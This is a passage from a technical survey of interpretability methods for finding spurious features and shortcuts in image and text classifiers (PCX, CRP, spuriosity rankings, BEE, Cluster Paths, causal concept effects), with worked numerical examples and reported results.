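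This frequency runs in the opposite direction to the one above. It is P(a | ŷ = k), the share of pictures assigned to the class that contain the feature. The two are closely related, because by Bayes' rule

P(ŷ = k | a) / P(ŷ = k) = P(a | ŷ = k) / P(a)

UNBOX ranks details by P(a | ŷ = k) alone, without accounting for how common each detail is among all the generated pictures. Image generators probably draw many birds on branches regardless of the classifier. Suppose branches appeared in 60% of the pictures that the classifier confidently called landbirds. This would be strong evidence that the classifier associates branches with landbirds if only 20% of all the generated birds had a branch, but weak evidence if 55% did. Keeping the details of the rejected pictures as well would make this comparison possible.

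Carnemolla and colleagues tested the details by using them to sort the training images into approximate groups and retraining a classifier with extra emphasis on the worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true groups. On CelebA, it was 90.0%, the same as with the true groups. The details were good enough to repair the classifier, but both shortcuts were already well known, and the retraining required the training images.

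Generated pictures can also separate features that always appear together in a dataset. For ImageNet classes, Carnemolla and colleagues generated a picture from each promising word and ranked the words by the classifier's probability instead of by frequency. One classifier often predicted "snorkel" for pictures of water, waves or sea animals, even without a snorkel. A collection of correctly classified snorkel photographs might not reveal this.

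The search is slow. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a class that uses all 1,000 rounds takes roughly four hours. The search also works poorly for cues that are hard to put into words. For example, it failed on howler monkeys, whose photographs often have dense foliage with subtle textures in the background.

### Counting explanations instead of features

Explanations supply the missing information without new inputs. Suppose that *f* and *g* both classify all 2,000 reviews correctly, and that a developer has a reliable way to find the decisive words in each review. The counts might look like this:

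| Feature | Reviews with it | Predicted negative by *f* and *g* | Decisive for *f* | Decisive for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating | 200 | 100% | 180 | 5 |
| "terrible" | 150 | 100% | 20 | 140 |

*f* and *g* predict each class equally often, but the explanations show that *f* relies on ratings and *g* mostly does not. The developer still has to decide whether a rating is an acceptable reason for a prediction.

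In *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023) count explanations for models that predict how a business process will end, such as whether an insurer will accept a claim. The inputs are records with named features, such as the type of customer and the steps completed so far. They use SHAP to score each feature value and keep the values that most influenced each prediction. They then sort the records into correct positive, wrong positive, correct negative and wrong negative predictions. Within each group, they search for recurring combinations of influential values, which they call *frequent explanation itemsets*. If {customer type = gold} recurs among the correct positive predictions, the model has often relied on gold status when it correctly predicted a positive outcome.

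To find the most distinctive itemsets, Rizzi and colleagues compare two classes of records, such as those predicted negative and those predicted positive. The score of an itemset *i* is

M(i) = |T₁ ∩ Tᵢ| / |T₁| − |T₂ ∩ Tᵢ| / |T₂|

where T₁ and T₂ are the two classes and Tᵢ is the set of records that have all the values in *i*. For low ratings in the film reviews, this gives 200/1,000 − 0/1,000 = 0.2. Tᵢ includes every record with those values, whether or not they mattered to the model, so the score would be the same for *f* and *g*. The explanations affect only which itemsets are available to score. A second comparison, between correct and wrong predictions, is impossible if the model makes no mistakes, since |T₂| is then zero.

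Rizzi and colleagues wanted to reduce mistakes, and the method does this well. In one test, the correct label was positive if the customer was under 60 and had gold status, but they altered the training labels so that silver status counted too. The itemsets for the wrong predictions all contained {customer type = silver}. Replacing the misleading values in the training data with random ones and retraining the model raised its F1 score (an average of precision and recall) from 0.76 to 0.96. On seven real datasets, each with three ways of representing the records, retraining with the top three itemsets improved the score in 19 of the 21 combinations and left it unchanged in the other two.

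The same procedure can protect shortcuts that produce correct answers instead of removing them. Before changing any values, Rizzi and colleagues set aside the training records that match the itemsets for correct predictions, because they assumed the model had learned those patterns correctly. If the records used to check the model had contained the same wrong labels for silver customers, its predictions for those customers would have counted as correct, and the procedure could have left the fault in place. The itemsets for correct predictions are still useful, but a person should read them before deciding what to protect.

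### Concepts that are enough for a prediction

A high SHAP score shows that a feature contributed to a prediction, not that the model would have made the same prediction from that feature alone. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts that meet this stricter condition. They define two kinds of explanation for the prediction on one image:

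- An *abductive explanation* is a smallest sufficient set. If the model keeps these concepts and loses all the others in the vocabulary, the prediction stays the same, and no part of the set would do.
- A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction while all the other concepts remain.

A set is "smallest" here if it stops being an explanation when any concept is removed from it, so one image can have several explanations of different sizes. Suppose a model outputs "ship" whenever it detects a harbour, or both the sea and a mast, and a photograph shows all three. The smallest sufficient sets are {harbour} and {sea, mast}. Removing any single concept doesn't change the prediction, so testing one concept at a time would make it seem that none matters. The smallest sets whose removal changes the prediction are {harbour, sea} and {harbour, mast}. Each contains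 at least one concept from every sufficient set. This relation holds generally, and one of the search algorithms uses it.

Canizales and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in CLIP's internal space. For "harbour", they average CLIP's encodings of captions such as "a photo of a harbour". They learn one linear map from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's space and another back. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's representation and the concept's direction, so it can be negative. Their vocabularies contain 150 to 300 common words.

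*Concept erasure* then changes the representation so that chosen concepts have a strength of zero. The version that Canizales and colleagues introduce computes

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

where z is the original representation, C contains the concept directions as columns, G = CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which does the work of an inverse even when the directions overlap completely. The list t contains the desired values: zero for an erased concept and the old value for the rest. Among all representations with those values, r is the closest to z. If a concept's direction c has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the formula reduces to r = z − (c·z)c. With z = (3, 2) and c = (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). They also tried two published erasure methods.

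With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so the search has to take shortcuts. The main one assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so a set can be checked with a single run of the model's last part. When Canizales and colleagues added random concepts to sufficient sets for correctly classified images, the prediction stayed the same in 71% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and class. The sufficient sets are therefore approximate. For contrastive sets, they prove that this check is correct even if the assumption fails.

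To describe a whole group of predictions, Canizales and colleagues choose a *behaviour*, such as "correctly classified as ship", and count in how many of its images each explanation occurs:

h(X) = number of images in the behaviour for which X is an explanation

This gives a histogram of explanations, with separate counts for abductive and contrastive ones and for positive and negative strengths. None of the images in the behaviour has to be misclassified. In their examples, {Harbour} was sufficient for some correctly classified ships and {Forest} for some correctly classified deer. Neither is part of the object being classified, so both are good candidates for a shortcut.

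With CLIP itself as the classifier, {Hunting} was sufficient for 74% of the correctly classified deer, {Wildlife} for 64%, and {Rack, Forest} for 62%. "Rack" presumably refers to antlers. The sets are minimal, so in the images explained by {Rack, Forest}, neither antlers nor forest was enough alone. The model combines a proper cue with the background in these images, which a ranking of single features would not show.

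An image can have hundreds or even thousands of explanations, but a developer may need only a few of them. For each of four behaviours examined in detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Canizales and colleagues also pooled images from different behaviours and found that each explanation then covered a much smaller share. This test usefully complements comparing a prediction frequency with the overall rate, because a developer would learn little about ships from an explanation that recurs for every class.

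### Do the same explanations come back?

A histogram could also reflect the particular images in the sample. Canizales and colleagues therefore split the images of a behaviour at random into two halves, compute a histogram for each, and compare the *K* most frequent explanations:

stability = (explanations in both lists) / (explanations in at least one list)

With K = 5 and four explanations in common, the two lists contain six different explanations, so the stability is 4/6 = 0.67. The experiments used values of K from 1 to 5. In most cases, the most frequent explanations were stable, and about equally so for correct and wrong predictions. With thousands of possible explanations, this much overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some combinations of algorithms, however, produced two lists with nothing in common. Long explanations score worse, partly because two explanations that differ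 by one concept count as completely different.

A stable explanation can still be wrong, because an error in the concept directions or in the map to CLIP would affect both halves. For satellite images of farmland that one model classified correctly, {Modest} was sufficient in 96% of cases, {Memorial} in 90% and {Jacket} in 88%. It seems unlikely that the model uses these concepts to recognise farmland. Canizales and colleagues suggest that, for this type of network, a poor map to CLIP may account for many of the implausible concepts. The results also depend on the erasure method. For cars, one method's two most frequent sufficient sets were a negative strength for "flight", in 88% of images, and {Taxi}, in 86%. Another method's most frequent set contained four concepts and covered only 17% of images.

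A further experiment casts some doubt on {Harbour} as well. Canizales and colleagues used an image editor to remove concepts whose erasure had changed the prediction from the photographs, for instance by replacing the sea around a ship with white, dirt or grass. The classifiers still assigned 96% of the edited images to their original class. Measurements showed that the removed concepts were still present in the internal representation.

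Canizales and colleagues conclude that the models may infer such concepts from the rest of the picture, for example inferring the sea from a ship even when the ship is on grass. The direction named "sea" may also partly represent ships, since captions about one often mention the other. In that case, erasing "sea" would also erase some of the ship, and keeping only "harbour" would keep some of it. The histogram would then correctly show which directions the model needs, but their names would make a model that recognises ships look like one that recognises water.

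## Grouping by what the model has learned inside

A pixel heatmap shows which part of a picture contributed to the output, but not which property of that part. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises the northern flicker, a woodpecker. For one photograph, the heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially a black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or how much the feathers contributed. Heatmaps for other species almost always highlight the head or upper body too.

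The heatmap adds the contributions of colour, texture and shape into one score per pixel. Different units inside the network may respond to each of these features, so their contributions can still be separated there.

### Relevance for internal units

LRP, which produces SpRAy's heatmaps, works backward from the output to the pixels and assigns relevance to every unit along the way. In an image network, the units that detect the same feature at different positions form a *channel*. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions gives its *concept relevance*, which measures how much that feature contributed to the output.

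Suppose the trays around two pears each have a total relevance of 8. A channel that responds to blue accounts for 7 of this for one pear, and a channel that responds to straight edges accounts for 7 for the other. The two heatmaps could look alike, and SpRAy would then put them in the same cluster, but their lists of concept relevances are clearly different.

Relevance is not the same as activation. In many networks, the score for class *k* is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it:

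fₖ = Σ꜀ wₖ꜀ a꜀ + bₖ

Here a꜀ is the activation of unit *c*, wₖ꜀ is its weight for the class, and bₖ is a constant. The natural relevance of the unit is wₖ꜀a꜀, so a unit with an activation of 5 and a weight of zero has no relevance.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also produces a separate heatmap for each channel. It sets the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero, then continues the backward pass to the pixels. To find out what a channel detects, a person looks at the pictures in which that channel is most relevant to a class. For the flicker, Achtibat and colleagues named the main channels "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" (two channels) and "elongated dots and stripes". The dotted texture of the plumage contributed most, which was not obvious from the ordinary heatmap.

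These names are subjective, and some channels have no good name. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that one unit may respond to several unrelated properties, and several units may respond to the same property. Sparse autoencoders try to separate such mixtures. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes them as promising when the spurious feature is simple, but often failing on data unlike the training data.

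### Typical and unusual strategies

Every input to a network has the same number of concept relevances, so they form vectors that are easy to cluster. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this in a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). They compute a vector ν for every training picture of a class and fit a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the vectors as a combination of bell-shaped clouds:

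p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Each cloud has a centre μᵢ, a matrix Cᵢ that describes its spread, and a weight λᵢ. The weights add up to one. The centre is a *prototype*, which represents one typical prediction strategy. A person can look at its largest entries and the training picture closest to it.

For a new prediction, log p(ν) measures how typical the model's reasons are of the class. The difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts have more or less relevance than usual. In one flamingo picture, for example, the relevance of water was unusually high and that of the colour red unusually low.

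An invented example shows what the likelihood can and cannot detect. Suppose a class "carton" has one prototype, with relevances of 6 for a watermark, 3 for cardboard and 0 for a cat. If these relevances vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood falls by half the squared distance from the prototype.

| Photograph | Watermark | Cardboard | Cat | Fall in log-likelihood |
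|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton with a watermark | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Carton without a watermark | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Cat in a carton | 1 | 2 | 5 | 25.5 |

The model classifies the carton without a watermark by its cardboard, which is the best reason in the table, but the score marks this prediction as unusual and the one based on the watermark as normal.

The real "carton" class in ImageNet is similar. Clustering had already revealed a watermark in Chinese characters on many of its pictures. Dreyer and colleagues found that this watermark was the most relevant concept in the class prototype. Among the training pictures far from the prototype, they also found a group showing tiger cats sitting in cartons. The network had used features of the cats to become more confident in "carton". When they increased the number of prototypes, one of the prototypes represented the pictures with cats.

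A search for unusual explanations would have found the cats but missed the watermark. Many methods for finding spurious behaviour look for outliers, on the assumption that most of the model's predictions are sound. But a shortcut that works for most of a class is the model's typical strategy, so the prototypes need checking as well. Checking them also helps to find a cue that every picture shares, since it would appear in the centre of a single cloud.

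Prototypes revealed several other problems in ImageNet, including dogs with tennis balls and white wolves behind fences. The class "Windsor tie" has many low-resolution training pictures, and one network associated blur with ties. When Dreyer and colleagues gave it a blurry picture from an unrelated collection, it predicted "Windsor tie", and PCX rated the prediction as typical. A high likelihood is therefore reassuring only if someone has checked that the prototype is acceptable.

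Dreyer and colleagues also compared relevances with activations. They fitted eight prototypes to eight related animal classes, such as cats, and assigned each new prediction to the most likely prototype. Depending on the network, 56% to 71% of assignments were correct with relevances from one version of LRP, compared with 28% to 40% with each channel's highest activation. This supports using relevance, but distinguishing classes such as lynx and tiger is a different task from distinguishing two reasons for predicting "carton".

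The mixture model also needs a lot of data. Fitting it to a layer with 512 channels means estimating more than 130,000 variances and covariances, while an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures. Dreyer and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when there are few pictures. They leave the choice of the number of prototypes to the user.

### Ranking the features behind each class

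A developer can also list the main features behind each class and check them one by one, instead of clustering the inputs. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*.

For each training picture of class *k*, they take the contributions wₖ꜀a꜀ of all the units in the last layer before the output, which form a vector ψ(x). They subtract the class average ψ̄ and apply *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles, along which the vectors vary most. The contribution of component *l* to the class score is

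αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

Adding these up gives the score, apart from a constant:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

For example, a picture's contributions in a two-unit layer might differ from the class average by (3, 1). If the components are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), then α₁ = 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and α₂ = 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. These add up to 4, the same as 3 + 1, because the analysis redistributes the score among directions without losing any of it.

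To see what a component represents, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey picture and change it to increase αₗ. They need a network that has had *adversarial training*, meaning training on inputs altered to cause errors, because with an ordinary network the result would look like noise. They generate pictures for the 128 components with the most variance and keep the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigns to the class.

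A person then looks at each generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps for all six. A component counts as spurious if the generated picture mainly shows something other than the class, the training pictures all show that same thing, and the relevance is mostly outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

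For hummingbirds, one component represented a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training pictures. Other components represented graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus plants for koalas. A person had to judge these components, but *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) found the same graffiti and bird feeder without human annotation. It mapped the relations between concepts inside a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

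Like *Spawrious*, Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* if it makes the model predict the class when the object is absent. They distinguish two ways this can happen. In a *spurious class extension*, the model predicts, for example, "hummingbird" for feeders without birds. This may not affect test accuracy, since the test set may not contain such pictures. A *spurious shared feature* occurs in two classes but more often in one of them. For example, a jet of water is more common in pictures of fireboats than in pictures of fountains, so the model classifies many fountains as fireboats. Error-based analysis could find the misclassified fountains, but it would miss the feeder problem if the test set has no pictures of feeders without birds.

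To confirm the class extensions, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for those that had a high αₗ but did not contain the object. They published 75 photographs for each of 100 features as *Spurious ImageNet*. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway.

For each class, a model's score on this dataset is the probability that it assigns a higher class probability to a random test picture of the class than to a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and the table shows averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection that includes some of the spurious features as separate classes.

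| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

The models are several years old, but the comparison is still useful. Training on more finely labelled data helped, though some features, such as the flag for "flagpole", remained a serious problem. Even a score of 1 would not prove that a model does not rely on the feature, because the model could classify every empty feeder as a hummingbird and still score 1 if it was more confident about real hummingbirds.

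The scores also don't measure how often the fault occurs in practice, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected photographs that had already misled some classifiers. They ran a smaller check without this selection, on ten photographs for each of three features. The adversarially trained network predicted the associated class for six of the pictures of feeders, eight of buildings by canals ("gondola") and seven of flags ("flagpole").

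Since the components add up to the class score, subtracting αₗ from that score whenever αₗ is positive removes a spurious component. This raised the adversarially trained network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Because the method subtracts the class average, it would miss a cue that contributed equally to the score of every picture in a class. That contribution would be part of the average and would not appear in any component. Like SpRAy, the method needs some variation in how much the model uses the cue.

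### Sorting pictures by their spurious features

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead take the five units in an adversarially trained network that add most to each class's score on average. A cue present in every picture can therefore rank high, but the top five units may represent much the same thing. When Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same network, the top five components for hummingbirds included the feeder, but the top five units didn't.

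People judged all 5,000 pairs of class and unit and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. A unit can be legitimate for one class and spurious for another. For example, a unit that detects flowers is fine for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

Moayeri and colleagues then use the spurious units to sort the pictures in each class. The *spuriosity* of a picture *x* is

(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / dᵢ

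where *n* is the number of spurious units for the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of unit *i*, and mᵢ and dᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. If one unit is two standard deviations above its mean and another is one below, the spuriosity is 0.5. Otters in water come near the top of their class, and otters on land near the bottom.

The bottom of the list is an easy place to find counterexamples, including ones that the model classifies correctly. But the ranking is relative, so if every otter were in water, the last pictures would just show less water.

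The ranking comes from a separate network. To measure how much a model depends on the features, Moayeri and colleagues compare its accuracy on the ten validation pictures with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest. This comparison uses the model's mistakes, but only after the ranking has shown where to look for them. All 89 models in the study did worse on the pictures with low spuriosity, by 10 to 30 percentage points.

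This gap varied more between classes than between models, and models tended to have large gaps for the same classes (the average correlation between two models was 0.69). Moayeri and colleagues conclude that training data influence these faults far more than model design does. This makes it more reasonable to use one network to search for another's faults, although the correlation is not high enough to rule out exceptions.

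In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower on pictures with high spuriosity. For "car wheel", it was 54.2 points lower. The spurious feature was the body of the car, and when it was prominent, models often predicted a type of car instead. Some of these pictures show a car more clearly than a wheel, so the labels may be wrong. A developer who looked only for pictures where the spurious feature helps would miss this effect.

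The method can be applied to a new dataset without repeating the adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet network's features fixed and fitted a new final layer to CelebA, which took minutes. For hair colour, they found units that responded to faces instead of hair. The pictures that activated these units most and least differed in skin colour, a pattern they believe nobody had reported in this well-studied dataset.

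### Reading associations from the weights

Some methods analyse a network's internal activations but still depend on its mistakes. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a model's activations into concepts without using labels for the spurious features. To decide which concepts are spurious, it measures how their activations change when it makes a small correction to false positives and false negatives. It can't make this measurement if the model has no mistakes on the available data.

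Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid this by examining a classifier's weights. Their method, BEE (originally called WASP), uses a model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and words into vectors in the same space. The classifier is a single layer with one weight vector for each class. Before training, the weight vector for "fire truck" is CLIP's vector for those words. Training then moves it towards whatever helps to recognise the fire trucks in the data, which may include firefighters.

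To find such associations, Păduraru and colleagues first caption the training pictures automatically and extract frequent words and phrases. A language model and a dictionary of related words then remove anything that refers to a class. For each remaining concept *c*, the score for class *k* is

s(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − minⱼ wⱼ · M(c)

where wₖ is the trained weight vector and M(c) is CLIP's vector for the concept. The second term is the concept's lowest similarity to any class. If "firefighter" has similarities of 0.30 to fire trucks, 0.12 to ambulances and 0.02 to peafowl, its score for fire trucks is 0.28. "Street", with 0.25, 0.24 and 0.20, scores only 0.05, because it is about equally similar to all three. BEE keeps the concepts that come before the point where the sorted scores level off.

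None of these steps uses the classifier's predictions, so BEE doesn't need any misclassified inputs. Two classifiers that make the same prediction for every available picture can still have different weights. If every fire truck in the data had a firefighter beside it, training could move the weights towards the concept of a firefighter, and BEE could detect that shift.

Păduraru and colleagues checked three associations from a CLIP model trained on ImageNet. They generated 1,000 pictures for each description. None of the pictures showed the associated class.

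| Picture | Correct class | Associated class |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% (fire truck) |
| Peafowl with firefighters | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% (American lobster) |
| The dog near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0.0% (crossword) |
| The dog with a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

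The rise in predictions of the associated class is better evidence than the fall in accuracy, since adding anything to a picture can distract from the animal. The firefighters had a very specific effect. For the dog near shrimp and pasta, more than half of the predictions were for neither the dog nor the lobster, so the association explains only part of the fall. Other ImageNet models also had trouble with the peafowl and firefighters. For instance, accuracy was 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and 81.5% for Swin-B, a newer design.

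A second experiment is closer to the problem of data without counterexamples, because Păduraru and colleagues removed all the counterexamples from three training sets, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They trained new classifiers with a penalty that kept the weights of all classes equally similar to the concepts BEE had found. For comparison, they used the same penalty with random concepts unrelated to the classes. The table shows the worst-group accuracy.

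| Dataset | No penalty | Random concepts | BEE's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| CelebA | 9.6% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CivilComments | 18.6% | 19.1% | 31.3% |

BEE clearly found something useful in Waterbirds and CivilComments, even though no training example contradicted the shortcut. On CelebA, the improvement was negligible.

BEE also works on text. In reports on chest examinations, it associated the phrase "chest examination" with the label "no finding", probably because reports without a disease tend to mention the examination. When the phrase was added to every report, the share of abnormal reports that the classifier recognised fell by 2.2%, which is a small but unwelcome effect in medicine.

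The list of candidate concepts limits what BEE can find. A caption is likely to mention firefighters but not a faint watermark or a slight colour cast. BEE also removes class-related concepts automatically, although it is difficult to judge which concepts those are. For offensive comments, the final list included "troll" and "hate", which a moderator might consider good evidence that a comment is offensive.

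### Rulers, timestamps and brightness in medical data

Pahde and colleagues compared several ways of finding spurious features in skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Some of the features were already in the data, such as rulers beside malignant skin lesions and pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. They also added one artificial feature to some examples from one class in each dataset: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness, or a second of static.

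For a network that recognised melanoma, a skin cancer, clustering pixel heatmaps revealed the black circle but not the rulers. Photographs with rulers were scattered across the map, probably because the rulers were in different places. When Pahde and colleagues instead clustered relevances from a layer inside the network, the photographs with rulers formed a distinct group.

They also clustered the channels instead of the photographs. In a table of relevances with a row for each photograph and a column for each channel, this means comparing columns instead of rows. Channels with similar columns contribute to the same predictions. Two unusual groups of channels responded to rulers and to a bluish tint.

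This search for unusual channels worked less well for the timestamp and the static. Pahde and colleagues explain that a dominant spurious feature may not look like an outlier, and recommend PCX for such cases. The extra brightness was also hard to recognise among the channels, but easy to find with SpRAy or PCX. Pahde and colleagues detected every feature with at least one method, but they knew in advance what most of the features were.

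Once someone has found a few affected inputs, they can use the network's activations to find more. Pahde and colleagues train a simple classifier to separate the activations of inputs with and without a ruler. The classifier's weights form a direction *h*, and the score of a new input x is h · a(x), where a(x) is the list of its activations. A person checks the highest-scoring inputs, corrects their labels, and repeats the process. These directions generally ranked affected inputs better than the best single unit did. The highest-scoring inputs included photographs with rulers and X-rays with pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

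Directions from layers near the output identified pacemakers, but directions from early layers did not. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a direction can identify a concept accurately while relying heavily on something correlated with it, which is the same problem the method is meant to find in the model. For example, a direction for rulers might partly represent the malignant lesions that rulers usually accompany.

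An imprecise direction makes repairs harder. One repair removes the direction from the activations only when the spurious feature seems to be present. After this repair, accuracy on the skin photographs was 87% without the black circle, but only 60% when Pahde and colleagues added the circle to photographs from every class. The repair worked better for endoscopy images with a timestamp (97% without the timestamp, 92% with it) and X-rays with extra brightness (81% and 76%).

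### Paths through several layers

PCX describes each input by its relevances in one layer. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) uses activations from several layers instead. It applies K-means to each chosen layer separately and describes an input by the sequence of clusters it falls into. For example, an input in cluster 2 of the first chosen layer, cluster 5 of the second and cluster 1 of the third has the path 2 → 5 → 1.

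A test of this used pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Cat pictures had a red patch and dog pictures a blue one, each with 90% probability. The network was right on 96.5% of test pictures with this pattern, but only 54% when the colours were random. Three paths accounted for almost all of the 10,000 pictures examined.

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in 4,576 |
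| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in 4,567 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

The two large paths separate both the patch colours and the animals almost perfectly, so on their own they are weak evidence of a shortcut. If every cat had a red patch and every dog a blue one, a network that recognised the animals could produce the same two paths. The exceptions are more informative, because at least 50 of the 52 cats on the "dog" path had a blue patch, and cats and dogs with other colours ended up together on the third path.

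Kroeger and Bindschaedler also examined a network that classifies hair colour. One path for grey hair consisted of men in formal suits, and one for blond hair mostly of women against warm-coloured backgrounds. These patterns are worth investigating, but the clusters come from activations, which can reflect a suit or background that has no effect on the output.

Larger models have many more paths. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used only four layers and still found 28,712 different paths. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the pictures, so a person who inspected all 1,000 would still miss more than half of the pictures.

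### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what a developer has to provide.

| Method | Access to a model | Data | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX | Relevances in one layer | Inputs sorted by class | Inspect prototypes and outlying groups |
| Class-wise components | Last-layer activations and weights | Training pictures with class labels | About 45 seconds per class, plus a second check |
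| Spuriosity rankings | Internals of a separate network; only predictions from the model being tested | Pictures with class labels | Judge five units per class |
| BEE | Weights of a layer on top of CLIP or a similar model | Training data with class labels | Check the final list |
| Concept directions | Activations in one layer | Some inputs known to have the spurious feature | Correct labels over several rounds |
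| Cluster Paths | Activations in several layers | A large sample of inputs | Inspect the common paths |

A developer who can see only a model's outputs cannot use most of these methods directly. They can instead examine a different network trained on the same data, as Moayeri and colleagues do, or generate pictures with UNBOX. The pictures that Carnemolla and colleagues generated for "baseball player" mostly reflected outdoor sports in general, which helps to explain why the classifier confused baseball with soccer.

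Of these methods, only concept directions need labelled examples of the spurious features at the start, and they need only a few. Computing time is rarely the main obstacle. For ImageNet, BEE needs 12 hours of one-time data preparation, then about two minutes for each CLIP-like model.

Human time is harder to reduce. Almost anyone can tell within seconds that graffiti is not part of a freight car, but in medicine, a model's unusual strategy may be a shortcut or a valid response to a rare form of a disease. Pahde and colleagues leave that decision to medical experts.

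## Testing whether a suspicious pattern drives the prediction

A cluster of similar explanations provides only a hypothesis about the model, because such a cluster can have several causes. The inputs may form a genuine subtype of the class. The explanation method may have created the pattern, as it probably did when "jacket" seemed sufficient for recognising farmland. Or the highlighted feature may just occur alongside the one the model uses.

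Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, show how a feature the model ignores can look important. They trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the network had learned to ignore colour. But TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the network's activations, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

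### Changing one feature at a time

Recolouring the bars is an example of an intervention test: change the suspected feature, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in the output. For *n* inputs with the feature, the average effect is

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)]

where xᵢ is an original input, xᵢ′ is the same input without the feature, and p is the model's probability for the class in question. Goyal and colleagues call the general version the *causal concept effect*:

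CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is an average, f(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the input instead of selecting inputs that already have it. A prediction frequency is computed on unedited inputs, where pears on blue trays may also be riper or better lit than pears on white ones. Changing only the tray colour in a photograph keeps the pear and the lighting the same.

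Suppose *f* (the tray model) and *g* (the shape model) both correctly classify four pears on blue trays, and the wholesaler then recolours the trays white. The table gives each model's probability for "pear".

| Photograph | *f*, blue | *f*, white | *g*, blue | *g*, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

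The average effect is 3.04/4 = 0.76 for *f* and 0.04/4 = 0.01 for *g*. The two models agree on every original photograph but differ on the edited ones. Like this test, every test in this section produces evidence that the original dataset doesn't contain.

A developer can also count how often the prediction changes. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) does this after removing a suspicious object from images of a class. For *f*, the prediction changes in three out of four photographs. The count leaves out the third photograph, where the probability fell by 0.39 but the prediction was still "pear".

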